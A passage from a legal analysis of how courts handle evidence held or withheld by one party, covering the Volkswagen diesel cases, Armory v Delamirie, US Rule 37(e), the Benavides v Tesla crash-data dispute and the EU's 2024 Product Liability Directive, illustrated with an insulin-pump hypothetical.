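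The defendant must then state specific facts about its own sphere and make any inquiries the court can reasonably expect. If it fails, the claimant's allegation counts as admitted and needs no proof. If it answers properly, the claimant must still prove the allegation and loses if doubt remains. The defendant does not have to supply everything the claimant needs to win. The pump's maker, for example, would have to say what the log recorded that night. If it replied that the log showed three button presses, the patient would have to prove otherwise.

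The 2020 judgment concerned a used Volkswagen Sharan, which the claimant had bought in 2014 for €31,490. Software in its diesel engine recognised the official laboratory test and increased the recirculation of exhaust gas, which kept nitrogen oxides within the legal limit. In normal driving, the engine recirculated less gas and emitted more nitrogen oxides. The claimant sued Volkswagen for intentionally harming him in a way that offended public policy. To succeed, he had to show that a board member, or someone else senior enough to represent the company, had the necessary knowledge and intent, but he had no access to Volkswagen's internal dealings.

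He could, however, point to the scale of the scheme. Volkswagen had used the software in an entire engine series worldwide, at considerable risk to the group and to the people who made the decision, and emission limits were central to its business. The Bundesgerichtshof thought these were sufficient indications that the board knew. Volkswagen replied that its investigations had so far produced no evidence that any board member had known. The court held that this reply was insufficient because Volkswagen had not explained who was responsible for what at the time, who reported to whom, or what inquiries it had made and with what result.

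Volkswagen objected that nobody could expect it to set out a negative fact in full, and that the buyer was fishing for information. The court answered that the lower court had asked for much less, and that a secondary burden inevitably brings out facts the claimant could not otherwise have learnt. Volkswagen also said that the buyer could have called the former board members as witnesses. But witnesses who risk prosecution can refuse to testify, and the buyer would then have had no evidence.

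The buyer returned the car and received €25,616.10 plus interest. The court deducted €5,873.90 for his use of the car. It calculated this by multiplying the price by the 52,229 kilometres he had driven and dividing by the 280,000 kilometres the car could be expected to run after he bought it.

The secondary burden may not have been essential to this result. The lower court had separately found that the former head of development knew of the software and approved it, and he was senior enough for Volkswagen to answer for him. But the rule did make later claims easier to bring. In November 2021 the Bundesgerichtshof held that a buyer did not have to identify the person at Volkswagen who had acted wrongly. The court set a limit in *VI ZR 505/19* (2021), holding that judges may not establish a deliberate deception by combining pieces of knowledge held by different people in a company, or attribute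 knowledge across separate companies in a group.

A secondary burden also depends on the holder's honesty. It is a burden of allegation, so the holder can satisfy it with a detailed account before anyone has tested whether the account is true. German procedure requires parties to tell the truth, but a claimant who suspects a false answer still needs evidence to refute it.

### How American regulators got an admission

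American regulators had obtained an admission from Volkswagen more than four years before that judgment, without having to prove what any manager knew. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). After tests by researchers at West Virginia University raised questions about Volkswagen's diesel emissions, the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) began to investigate and refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the results. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a joint release of 18 September 2015, records that Volkswagen admitted that month that its cars contained "defeat devices", after the agencies had demanded an explanation. A later CARB letter dates the admission to 3 September.

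The public events came afterwards. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. Volkswagen withdrew its application in October, about two weeks after the agency announced that it was withholding certification, according to Gardner Web's *VW withdraws all 2016 model diesels in US*. The withdrawal had a separate cause. *Volkswagen's Withdrawal of EPA Application Is Not Because of 'Defeat Device' (Update)* (Stevenson, 2015) reports that Michael Horn, Volkswagen's American chief, told Congress that the emissions system also included another software feature, which the company should have disclosed. By then Volkswagen had confessed to the defeat device.

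The agencies had leverage because Volkswagen could not sell the new cars without certificates, whereas a German buyer's claim put only the price of one used car at stake. But the certification requirement had failed to expose the software for years. The EPA had certified the earlier models because they passed its laboratory tests, and roughly 482,000 of them had reached American buyers. Requiring Volkswagen to explain itself helped only after outsiders had found a discrepancy.

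Volkswagen's September admission was still incomplete. It covered 2.0-litre cars from model years 2009 to 2015, as CARB later confirmed. CARB staff then tested an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg on unusual driving cycles, and CARB reported the same kind of behaviour in both. On 2 November the EPA issued a second notice, covering 3.0-litre vehicles, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen eventually agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes a scheme that included lying and obstructing justice. A regulator that relies on an explanation from the party holding the evidence therefore needs a way to check it.

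### A fact that nobody knows

Volkswagen could at least question its own managers. Suppose instead that the insulin pump released the overdose because a weak battery interacted with a software update in a way no engineer had tested, and that the log stopped recording just beforehand. The maker knows far more than the patient about the pump in general, but it does not know what caused this overdose.

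If the maker cannot tell whether its pump malfunctioned, its failure to explain the overdose is not evidence of a malfunction. It would have no explanation whether or not the pump malfunctioned, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Morrison's missing licence, by contrast, counted against her because almost anyone with a licence would have produced it. The secondary burden does not help the patient either. The maker can honestly describe its inquiries and report that they found nothing, and the patient still has to prove the malfunction.

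A court or legislature could still place the loss on the maker, but it would need a reason other than the maker's knowledge. It might say that the maker could have tested the combination before selling the pump, or built a log that kept recording when the battery ran low. AI developers are often in the same position. A developer may hold every test result for its model and still not know how the model will behave in an untested situation.

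## Adverse inference from evidence that is withheld or destroyed

When a party that holds the evidence knows what caused an accident and withholds it, its silence may reveal a good deal, and courts have long drawn an adverse inference against it. The strength of that inference depends on why the evidence is missing, which the challenger can seldom find out.

### The goldsmith and the boy

*Armory v Delamirie* came before Chief Justice Pratt in the Court of King's Bench in 1722. A chimney sweeper's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The goldsmith's apprentice pretended to weigh it, took out the stones and told his master that it came to three halfpence. The master offered the boy that sum, but he refused it and asked for the jewel back. He sued after getting back only the empty socket.

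The boy could prove that the shop had kept his jewel but not what it was worth. Several jewellers testified to the value of a jewel "of the finest water" (the highest quality) that would fit the socket. Legal Action Group's *Desert island judgments* reproduces Pratt's direction to the jury that, unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest water, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best jewels. The jury did so.

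Pratt's presumption applied only to the jewel's value, and only after the boy had proved the taking. The socket limited the size of the jewel that could be presumed, and the goldsmith could avoid the presumption by producing the real one. Lawyers associate *Armory v Delamirie* with a much broader Latin maxim, *omnia praesumuntur contra spoliatorem*, under which a court presumes everything against a wrongdoer who destroys evidence. English courts still invoke the case, and Regan, in *Strange but true*, lists phone hacking, professional negligence and injury claims among the areas it affects.

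Most jewels are not of the finest water, so Pratt was asking the jury to do more than estimate the likely value. The direction makes sense as a penalty for cheating. There is also an argument that the jury's assumption was probably correct.

### Why silence can reveal bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a formal version of this argument in 1981, for sellers who know more than their customers about what they are selling. It also applies to the goldsmith. Suppose his stone is equally likely to be worth any whole number of pounds from 1 to 10, and the jury awards the average, £5.50, if he does not produce it. A goldsmith with a stone worth £5 or less would produce it and pay less. Any stone still hidden is therefore worth £6 to £10, or £8 on average.

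A jury that realises this will award £8 against a silent goldsmith, so goldsmiths with £6 and £7 stones will produce theirs. The average value of the stones still hidden then rises to £9, and then to £9.50, until only a goldsmith with a £10 stone has nothing to gain by producing it. A jury that assumes a hidden stone has the highest possible value will therefore be correct.

The argument holds only if the goldsmith has the stone, the jury knows that he has it, and he cannot pass off a cheaper stone as the real one. He must also be able to produce the real stone without expense or trouble, and have no other reason to withhold it.

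Even a modest cost of producing the stone changes the result. If the goldsmith must pay £2 to get it back from a customer, the same reasoning leaves the £6 to £10 stones hidden, and an accurate award would be their average, £8. Pratt's £10 would then overcharge most silent goldsmiths. But it would also lead goldsmiths with £6 and £7 stones to produce them, because they would pay £8 or £9 in total instead of £10. A court that wants to see the evidence may therefore have a reason to presume something worse for the silent party than it believes.

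Innocent reasons for secrecy weaken the inference too. Suppose the probability that a product is defective is 30% before anyone considers the maker's silence. Makers withhold 80% of test results that reveal a defect and 20% of results that do not. The likelihood ratio of silence is 80/20 = 4, so:

*posterior odds = 30/70 × 4 ≈ 1.71*

The probability of a defect rises to about 63%, enough for a claimant to win under the ordinary civil standard. If makers also withhold 60% of their good results to protect trade secrets or other customers' data, the ratio falls to 80/60, and silence raises the probability only to about 36%, even though the court sees the same silence in both cases.

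Some makers may also have no results to withhold. If half of all makers never ran the test, and the rest behave as in the first example, 90% of makers with a defective product and 60% of the others will be silent.

| Why makers are silent | Silent if defective | Silent if not defective | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a defect after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They hide mostly bad results | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |
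| They also keep many good results secret | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 36% |
| Half of them have no results | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |

A court rarely knows these percentages, but it can remove some of the excuses for withholding evidence. If the maker of the insulin pump says its log contains trade secrets, the judge can order the maker to show the log only to the patient's expert. A maker that still refuses has one fewer innocent reason, so its refusal is stronger evidence against it than before the order. The excuse that no evidence exists is harder to remove, and it also gives a maker some reason not to run the test.

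### Lost electronic data under Rule 37(e)

Unlike the goldsmith, who could have produced the jewel, a company that has wiped its server cannot produce the data, and the court must decide how to treat the loss. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic data. The present version took effect on 1 December 2015, after what Allman (2015) describes as a four-year effort by the Civil Rules Advisory Committee, which drafts such rules.

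Suppose the pump's maker has lost the patient's log. The judge starts with three questions:

1. Did the maker have a duty to preserve the log? The duty arises once a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. *Amended Rule 37(e)* explains that the rule took this duty from existing case law and did not change when it begins. If the maker deleted the log in a routine clean-up before it had any reason to expect a claim, the rule does not apply.
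2. Did the maker lose the log because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it? The rule does not demand perfection, so a flood at a well-run data centre would probably not count.
3. Is the log irreplaceable? If the pump's own memory chip holds a copy, the patient can get the data from there, and the rule again does not apply.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the consequences depend on harm and intent. When the loss has prejudiced the patient, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" (rule quoted in Skadden, 2018). The judge might make the maker pay some of the patient's costs, or let both sides tell the jury how the log disappeared.

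A judge may impose the most severe measures only after finding that the maker acted with intent to deprive the patient of the log's use in the lawsuit. The judge may then presume that the log was unfavourable to the maker, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the maker. Skadden notes that the patient need not prove prejudice separately, because the intent itself suggests that the log would have helped her. A judge who finds intent may still choose a milder measure. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, the drafters revised their note to emphasise that culpability alone does not justify harsh measures.

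All this applies only to electronic information. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, notes that the amendment left the law on tangible evidence as it was. In some courts, a careless maker could therefore face a harsher inference for losing a paper logbook than for losing the same entries on a server.

### Whether to require intent

Before 2015 the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether negligence could be enough for an adverse inference. Several, including those for the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits, had held that it could, at least in some circumstances. The best-known decision was the Second Circuit's *Residential Funding* (2002), which Allman (2020) cites for allowing the inference after negligent or grossly negligent conduct.

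The drafters rejected that decision by name. They wrote in their note, which the legal software company Logikcull quotes, that negligent behaviour "does not logically support that inference". A careless company loses harmless and damaging logs at the same rate, so the loss has a likelihood ratio of 1. The drafters also worried that companies would keep everything for ever, at great expense, if they could lose a case because someone overwrote a backup tape. Companies that operate nationally wanted one standard, which Allman (2024) identifies as an aim of the new rule.

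The Second Circuit justified its rule differently, reasoning that each party should bear the risk of its own negligence. The patient has lost her best evidence whether the maker destroyed it on purpose or by mistake, and she could not have prevented either. Companies also have less reason to take care if careless loss has few consequences. Some lawyers called the amendment the "end of sanctions", according to Allman's 2020 article.

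Intent is also hard for a challenger to prove, because the person who deleted the file and most of the people who know why work for the holder. For example, a patient who could not prove a malfunction without the log must now prove what someone at the company intended when the log disappeared. The rule also leaves intent undefined, as Logikcull complains.

The drafters' logic is sound when a court knows that a loss was careless, but courts often don't know this. Suppose there are 1,000 logs from disputed overdoses, and 300 of them show a malfunction. Accidents destroy 5% of all the logs, and makers deliberately destroy another 10% of the logs that show a malfunction. Of the 80 logs that go missing, 35 showed no malfunction and 45 did. Makers destroyed 30 of those 45 deliberately.

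If one log is missing, a judge should put the probability that it was deliberately destroyed at 30/80, or about 38%, and so should not find intent. But the probability that the log showed a malfunction is 45/80, or about 56%, so she would be right to think that the pump probably malfunctioned. Rule 37(e) would still stop her from instructing the jury to draw that conclusion, although she could let it hear about the loss. This result depends on how common deliberate destruction is. If makers destroy only 2% of damaging logs, the probability of a malfunction falls below 40%, and the drafters' caution looks sensible.

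Other laws rely less on proof of intent. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective when the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered. The US Commerce Department can use adverse facts against a company that does not cooperate fully with a trade investigation.

### The missing snapshot in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The lawsuit over the 2019 Key Largo crash became a long dispute over one set of data, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes in its *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). After a crash, a Tesla's computer compiles its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into an "augmented video" that shows what the car's systems detected and what they told the car to do.

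The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs. It said it could not find a snapshot under either of the two identifiers it used to index such files, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to hand over any augmented video that existed. At a second hearing in May, Tesla said it had no further log data.

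That August the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' hacker, known as greentheonly, objected strongly. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who later testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching on the unit starts automatic processes that could put the snapshot at risk.

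The two sides agreed that the hacker could examine the unit's contents himself. Within minutes of opening a forensic copy on his laptop, he found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

He used it to make an augmented video, which the jury later saw. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and it planned a path straight through the parked truck. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the car's speed as about 62 miles per hour, at which a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the system had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer said the same video showed that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react.

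### What the judge found

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to rule that Autopilot was defective and unreasonably dangerous. She decided the motion in April 2025.

| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | Tesla's answer | Judge's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Tesla have the snapshot? | Yes, from the day of the crash | Yes, but its searches had missed it | Yes, all along |
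| Why did Tesla not produce it? | It hid the data deliberately | A reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight | Negligence, with too little evidence of intent |
| Did Tesla try to destroy it? | Yes, on its servers and later in the car's own unit | It denied any wilful misconduct | Not persuaded that it did |
| Did the delay harm the plaintiffs? | Yes, enough to justify the severest sanctions | No, they had the data well before trial | It cost them time and money but did not damage their case |

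Bloom refused both requests and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot, including their lawyers' and experts' fees. She applied Rule 37(b), which deals with disobedience of discovery orders. Rule 37(e) would not have helped the plaintiffs because their own experts had recovered the data, so it was no longer lost. Recovering the data also weakened their claim of prejudice, since they still had three months to prepare for trial.

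A Florida state judge took a harsher view of Tesla in a lawsuit over another death. According to CleanTechnica (2025), the company produced about 5,200 pages in March 2025 that included none of the reports it had to disclose. It then delivered 123,000 pages of reports, photographs, videos and test documents on 25 July, four days before a hearing on sanctions. In October the judge found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two discovery orders from 2023 and granted sanctions. The finding does not directly concern the Key Largo snapshot, but the state judge could infer intent from written orders and missed deadlines. In Bloom's court, Tesla could argue that the magistrate judge's instruction of March 2024 had never become a written order.

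### What the jury heard

More evidence about the data came out at the trial in the summer of 2025. About two months after the crash, police investigator David Riso had taken the car's control units to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla later withdrew that account because the unit had transmitted data at the time of the visit.

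Thadani and Siddiqui also report testimony from an Autopilot manager that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. The plaintiffs' law firm, Singleton Schreiber, summarises testimony by David Shoemaker, an Autopilot manager, who thought the deletion or move was probably accidental but could not say how or why it happened. Tesla's lawyer told the jurors that the company would "never think about hiding" data that helped its defence.

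In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about its handling of the data. According to Tesla, Judge Bloom ruled after the jury had heard this evidence that it was irrelevant to punitive damages, then refused to give a corrective instruction or declare a mistrial. Tesla also said she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that its handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects.

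Tesla had a fair point about relevance. The jurors could watch the video, so they did not need to infer what it showed. They could only infer that Tesla had thought itself at fault, but a claim of defective design depends on the car, not on what the company did afterwards. If Tesla's engineers had tried to hide the snapshot, that might still have been some evidence of a defect, because they knew the system better than anyone. That reasoning requires them to have hidden it deliberately, though, and Bloom had not been persuaded that they had.

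Nobody outside the jury knows how much the data dispute affected the verdict, though two people who were not jurors have given their views. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla's motion quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

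Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives the total verdict as $329 million. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Naibel Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Dillon Angulo, plus the $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She said that the trial evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The case was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed a brief urging the court to vacate the award. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the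 judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it after a similar accident today. Without his copy, the plaintiffs would have had no proof that the car had sent a snapshot. The jury would probably have accepted Tesla's explanation that it had never received one, and would have had little reason to draw any inference from the missing snapshot.

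## The EU Product Liability Directive of 2024

Under the EU Product Liability Directive of 2024, a court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it has a duty to disclose, whatever its reason. Rule 37(e), by contrast, requires proof of intent for its most severe measures.

This rule comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. A directive sets goals that member states must achieve through their own laws, so a German court, for example, will apply this one through a German statute. The directive's recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, explain the purpose of the rules and help courts interpret them.

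### Liability without fault

An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to show that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The court considers what the public may expect, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and recital 31 gives a lapse of concentration as an example. This could weaken the defence of the insulin pump's maker, which was that the patient had pressed the wrong buttons while half asleep. If wearers can be expected to do that, a pump that lets them take several times their usual dose may be defective even though it carried out every command correctly.

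Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's own device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Only natural persons (human beings) can claim compensation, which covers death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work and to data used for work. A company whose records an AI agent deleted would need another legal basis for its claim, as would a person who suffered only discrimination or a breach of privacy.

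The new rules apply to products that companies first supply or put into service in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December" and kept the 1985 directive only for products from before that date, so neither directive would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) removed this gap in May. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a major software update may bring one under the new rules. Under recital 40, a product that the maker substantially changes through a software update counts as newly supplied on the day of the change.

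### Getting the evidence

Under Article 9, once a claimant has brought her case and presented "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim", the maker must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The directive sets no numerical probability for plausibility, but the threshold must be well below proof, because a claimant who could already prove her case would hardly need the maker's evidence. A claimant who suspects her device but has nothing to connect it to her injury would probably not meet the threshold.

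The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, partly to prevent vague searches through irrelevant material. The pump patient could ask for her own log and for tests of the dosing software, but probably not for all of the engineers' emails. National law decides how specific her request must be. Someone who has never seen a company's files cannot easily name the documents she wants, so a court that required her to name them could make Article 9 almost useless to her.

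Trade secrets do not automatically excuse a maker from disclosure. The court weighs them when it decides how much disclosure to order, and it can then limit access to the documents and the hearing to a few people or allow redacted copies.

The court may also order the maker to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents the maker must create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A maker with millions of log entries might have to produce a short table of the nights on which its software ordered unusually large doses. Such an order would have helped the Florida plaintiffs who received 123,000 pages from Tesla. The recital covers only "available evidence", so it apparently does not require a maker to run new tests.

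The court can also order the claimant to hand over evidence, such as her medical records or the device itself, if the maker shows that it needs the evidence to counter the claim.

Recital 43 leaves several matters to national law, including disclosure before a case begins, disclosure by third parties and sanctions for disobeying a disclosure order. A patient who needs the log to decide whether to sue may therefore have to sue before she can get it. If only a hospital has a copy, she has to rely on national law to get it from the hospital.

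### What the court must presume

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but sets out when the court must presume a defect or a causal link. The maker may rebut either presumption.

| Provision | What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a) | The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
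| Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| Article 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Recital 46's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in foreseeable use. The reasoning resembles Chief Baron Pollock's about the falling barrel, but it concerns the bottle rather than the bottler's behaviour, so the court does not have to guess how common careless bottlers are.

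Breaches of mandatory safety rules include selling a product that cannot record its own operation where EU or national law requires it to. Without this rule, a maker might gain by building a pump that kept no log, because it would have no log to disclose. But the presumption helps claimants only where a law requires the log, and it does not clearly cover a log that the pump recorded properly and someone later deleted. A court would have to decide whether the maker had failed to disclose evidence "at its disposal", or rely on national sanctions instead.

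Article 10(4) applies when a maker has disclosed its evidence and the court still cannot tell what happened. Under recital 48, judges should consider the complexity of the product, such as an innovative medical device, and of the technology, such as machine learning. The claimant must argue that she faces excessive difficulties in proving her case, but she does not have to prove those difficulties. If her claim concerns an AI system, she need not explain the system's particular characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish, since that would require the technical understanding she lacks.

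This presumption is odd because the basic fact and the presumed fact are almost the same. The claimant shows that a defect is likely, and the court treats it as proved. In effect, the article lowers the standard of proof for cases that are too hard to prove in the ordinary way.

### Pacemakers and a vaccine

The 1985 directive put the whole burden of proof on the claimant and contained none of these presumptions, but the EU's Court of Justice had already eased that burden. In *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik* (2015), a manufacturer had warned that a sealing component in some of its pacemakers might deteriorate and let the battery run down early. Surgeons replaced the pacemakers of two German patients, and nobody tested the old ones. A health insurer sued over the cost of the operations. The Court held that an implanted pacemaker or defibrillator may count as defective if it belongs to a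 series with a potential defect, even if nobody has shown that the particular device was faulty.

If one pacemaker in 100 had a bad seal, each pacemaker the surgeons removed would have been 99% likely to be sound. The judgment still makes sense, because a patient whose life depends on the device is entitled to expect a lower than 1% chance that it will suddenly stop, so the risk itself is the defect. Recital 30 now adopts a similar principle for products in the same production series as one "already proven to be defective". This principle could fit software rather well, since every pump with the same version runs the same code, but courts have not yet decided whether a software version is a production series.

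In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a Frenchman had received three injections of a hepatitis B vaccine in 1998 and 1999, begun to feel ill in August 1999 and been diagnosed with multiple sclerosis the following year. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease. The Court allowed national judges to infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the short interval between injection and illness, the lack of family history and a significant number of similar reports. But it did not allow a national rule that such facts always prove causation, because the directive placed the burden of proof on the claimant.

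Article 10 now makes some presumptions compulsory, but the vaccine claim might still have failed. The family could have relied on Article 10(4), because Recital 48 gives the link between a medicine and the onset of a disease as an example of a complex causal question. They would still have had to show that the vaccine was a likely cause. Reports of similar cases, however many, cannot show that without data on how many unvaccinated people develop the disease.

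### A claim in which the maker discloses

Suppose a patient in Germany buys an insulin pump in 2027. A machine-learning program reads her blood sugar from a sensor and chooses each dose, and the maker keeps the log. One morning her husband finds her unconscious with very low blood sugar, and she suffers lasting injuries. She thinks the program gave her too much insulin. The maker thinks a stomach infection kept her body from absorbing her dinner, so a reasonable dose turned out to be too much.

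The patient sues and presents her hospital records, with a statement from her doctor that such a steep overnight fall is unusual. The judge finds the claim plausible and orders the maker to disclose the log, the program's test reports and a newly compiled table of similar incidents. The test reports contain trade secrets, so only the patient's lawyer and expert may read them. The maker asks for her messages from that evening, and one of them mentions feeling slightly sick.

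The log shows that the program doubled her usual dose at two in the morning, after the sensor reported a sharp rise in blood sugar. Her expert thinks the reading was an error that a safe program would have ignored, while the maker's expert thinks the rise was real. Neither can work out why the program reacted as it did, because the decision came from millions of numerical settings learned from other patients' data.

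The maker has disclosed its evidence, so Article 10(2)(a) does not apply. The pump kept the required log and met the other safety rules. A doubled dose after a reported rise is also a much less obvious malfunction than an exploding bottle. The patient can therefore rely only on Article 10(4). The judge accepts that proof is excessively difficult and puts the probability of a defect at 60%. If 60% is enough for "likely", he must presume the defect.

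She still needs a causal link. Unconsciousness from low blood sugar is typical of a pump that gives too much insulin, so the judge can presume the link under Article 10(3), at least if a presumed defect counts as an established one. If it doesn't, she can use Article 10(4) again and show that the link is likely. Suppose the judge also finds a 60% probability that the defect, if there was one, caused her injury. She then wins even though the probability that a defect existed and caused the injury is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Lord Leggatt uses the same arithmetic in his case about the oxygen supply to show a mistake to avoid, but Article 10(4) expressly lets a court presume both elements.

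The maker can contest the conditions for the presumption. It can argue that proof is not so difficult, because anyone could run the night's readings through the program again. It might also show the readings to ten specialists and find that nine would have doubled the dose. If that evidence lowers the probability of a defect to 40%, a defect is presumably no longer likely, so the presumption does not arise.

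If the presumption arises, the maker has to rebut it. Article 10(5) gives the maker that right but does not set how strong its evidence must be. Under Section 292 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, a party normally defeats a statutory presumption only by proving that the presumed fact is false. A German judge who remained unsure would therefore decide against the maker, as under the stronger of the two American presumptions. Courts elsewhere in the EU might require less proof.

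### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The maker may also accept that the pump was defective and rely on the development-risk defence. It must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the maker actually knew. If the pump failed because of an untested combination of a weak battery and new software, the maker would probably lose, because engineers already knew how to test that combination.

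Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that the behaviour causes. This counts against an argument that AI developers might make, that nobody could have predicted what their program did. But the recital concerns what makes a product defective, and the defence applies to products that are already defective. Courts will have to decide whether a developer who knew that its program could do something unexpected was able to "discover" the particular fault. If general awareness is enough, the defence will rarely help AI developers; otherwise, a developer could sometimes escape liability because its system is hard to understand.

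Recital 52 applies the test to the whole period in which the product was under the maker's control, which lasts as long as the maker can send updates. A fault that researchers learn to detect in 2029 may therefore defeat the defence for a pump sold in 2027. For the same reason, a maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the fault appeared only after the sale if it came from software under the maker's control or from the maker's failure to supply a safety update. The maker is not responsible if it supplied an update and the owner never installed it.

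### The same claim when the maker refuses

Suppose the judge makes the same order, but the maker refuses to produce the log because it would reveal how its program works. The judge offers to let only one expert see the log, and the maker still refuses. The judge must then presume a defect under Article 10(2)(a). The patient does not have to show that a defect is likely or that proof is difficult. The patient's plausible claim and the maker's refusal are enough, even if the judge would have put the probability of a defect at 30%.

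The pump maker's refusal to disclose evidence does not by itself establish that the defect caused the patient's injury. Article 10(4) may not help her, because it applies where the claimant has difficulty "despite the disclosure of evidence", and here the maker disclosed nothing. Article 10(3) requires damage typical of "the defect in question", but nobody has identified a defect. The sensible answer is to presume the defect she alleged, a tendency to give too much insulin, and to treat her low blood sugar as typical of it. Otherwise the maker could improve its position on causation by withholding evidence. A patient who blamed the pump for kidney damage a year later would find it much harder to prove that the defect caused the injury.

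The maker may still try to rebut the presumption, but the best evidence for that is usually in the files it has refused to disclose. If it offers one of those files, such as a log, on the last day of the trial, national procedural rules determine whether it is too late.

A maker with very damaging evidence may prefer to refuse disclosure and lose the case. Suppose 500 wearers have similar injuries worth €200,000 each, and the log and test reports would let all of them win. Disclosure could then cost the maker €100 million. Refusal costs €200,000 in this case and in each later case where a wearer has a plausible claim. If only 50 of the 500 ever sue, the maker pays €10 million and keeps the evidence secret. Member states can make refusal more expensive with fines, because national law governs sanctions. Article 19 may also help a little. It requires states to publish final appeal judgments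 in cases under the directive and the Commission to collect them in a public database, where other wearers could learn that a maker had lost by withholding evidence.

### What "likely" means

According to recital 48, national standards of proof often require a high degree of probability. German law sets no figure, but suppose the judge in the first version of the pump claim would normally require 90%. A claim that he considers 60% probable would fail under the usual rule, but it would succeed under Article 10(4) if "likely" means more probable than not.

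The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. A strict court could require a probability of 70%, in which case the patient would lose, while a lenient one might accept a serious possibility of less than 50%. The benefit of Article 10(4) also depends on the country's usual standard of proof. Irish courts already decide civil claims on the balance of probabilities, so if "likely" means above 50%, the article gives an Irish patient almost no new help on this point.

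Industry critics object that Article 10 reverses the burden of proof in practice. Recital 48 instead describes the lower requirement as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". The table compares the rules for a court that applies a 90% standard of proof and reads "likely" as above 50%. Under a reversal, the maker would have to prove to the same 90% standard that there was no defect.

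| Probability of a defect on all the evidence | Usual rule | Article 10(4) | Reversal of the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Maker wins | Maker wins | Maker wins |
| 30% | Maker wins | Maker wins | Patient wins |
| 60% | Maker wins | Patient wins | Patient wins |
| 95% | Patient wins | Patient wins | Patient wins |

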